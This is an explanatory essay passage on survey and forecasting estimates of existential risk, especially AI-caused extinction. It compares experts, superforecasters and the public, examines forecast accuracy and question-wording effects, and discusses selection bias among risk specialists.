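In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI or other threats to humanity. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants estimated the risks, read each other's arguments and could then revise their estimates. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows the median estimates.

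| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' estimates moved only slightly closer during the tournament, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Like the survey answers that Sjöberg analysed, the forecasts seem to reflect both knowledge of each danger and a general tendency to see risk.

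Some other specialists give higher figures. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares Ord's total with the tournament's results, but his total includes existential catastrophes other than extinction. *Extinction of the Human Species* also describes a survey of 2,778 people who had published research on AI. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. According to the review, such estimates involve some guesswork.

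### How accurate were the forecasters?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The next table shows the probabilities they had given to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

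| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. So people who study technology don't always underestimate how fast it will develop. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

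These results don't show that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and the system then has to kill nearly everyone. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of such a system by 2100 and a 0.5% chance that it would cause extinction. The risk is

0.8 × 0.005 = 0.4%.

If rapid progress makes her certain that the system will exist by 2100, the risk rises only to 0.5%. It would rise much further if she also decided that a system built sooner would be harder to control. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so we can't use the results to decide which group to believe.

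Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents estimated when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

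The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could be far less severe than extinction, so this finding doesn't replace the estimates from 2022.

### The public's stated probability of extinction

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the average was 26%. About 13% answered exactly zero. The median was five times the experts' estimate from the tournament and about 40 times the superforecasters'.

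The next table converts these estimates into expected deaths, as in the earlier comparison with road crashes. It spreads each risk evenly over the years to 2100 and includes only the 340 million people in the United States.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Risk per year | Expected US deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.005% | 17,000 |
| Public's commonest answer, 1% | 0.013% | 44,000 |
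| Experts, 3% | 0.039% | 133,000 |
| Public's median, 15% | 0.195% | 663,000 |

Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year. If we count only people alive today, extinction from AI is a smaller danger than road crashes by the superforecasters' estimate and a much larger one by the experts'. The two dangers are almost equal by the public's most common answer.

Most people still gave the danger little attention. In the same survey, 68% said they worried at most a little about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. Judged by either group's forecasts, many Americans therefore overestimated the probability of extinction without being very troubled. Some of them, though, may have worried about extinction and still said that AI hardly bothered them day to day.

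It's also doubtful that people meant the percentages they gave. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities offered descriptions instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction by AI. In the June survey, only about half gave a figure below 15%. If people's views had not changed and they understood both questions the same way, at least 16% of Americans would call a risk of 15% or more "not at all likely".

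The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect of wording. When it asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The low-probability examples that came with the question may have drawn people towards tiny numbers. Whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk can therefore depend on how a researcher asks. Wording probably influences specialists less, since many had already thought about the figures, but the institute had not tested this.

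ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project running until 2028, plans to ask Americans how they perceive such risks and how much action they want on them compared with other problems. Asking the same people both questions would help show whether rating a risk as likely leads people to give it high priority.

### Do specialists escape these biases?

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most.

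The experts' most common concerns did not match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, where people trust it too much or use it unsafely, ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity. Races between developers or countries to build AI tied for first in severity but were not among the five most common concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more prominent in experts' minds, which would be the kind of error that the availability heuristic produces in anyone.

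There are other explanations for this mismatch. Different people answered the two questions, because experts rated severity only for subjects they knew but could choose their concerns from the whole list. Experts on overreliance may think it fairly mild, while experts in other fields worry about it. Some experts may also have cared about harms that the severity scale left out. The ranks exaggerate small differences, since the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The mismatch shows that experts' attention can differ from their estimates of harm, but not that either is mistaken.

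The experts' probabilities are also much higher than those from the tournament, but the gap is weak evidence that experts have become more worried, because the two used different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the tournament required the deaths of about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. In 2022 the tournament's experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

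A more basic objection is that people who choose to study a danger usually already believe in it. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its members consider extinction an urgent problem. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

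Self-selection could strongly skew expert opinion. Suppose 500 students think AI is very dangerous and another 500 think it is nearly harmless. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second decide to study AI risk, the field gains 100 worried people and five unworried ones. About 95% of these new experts believed in the danger before they began their research, although the students as a whole were evenly divided.

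The experts may still be right. Some may have entered the field because they had looked at the evidence, and they may know about dangers that others have missed. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who fear AI may refuse to help build it, which would leave AI companies with less worried staff. To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they chose a field and ask them again after several years in it.

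Superforecasters have less of a stake in any one danger, but their experience can mislead them too. On the tournament's short-term questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of predicting no change. Expecting little change is sensible when most feared events don't happen, but it may partly explain why superforecasters gave an AI gold medal by 2025 only a 2.3% chance.
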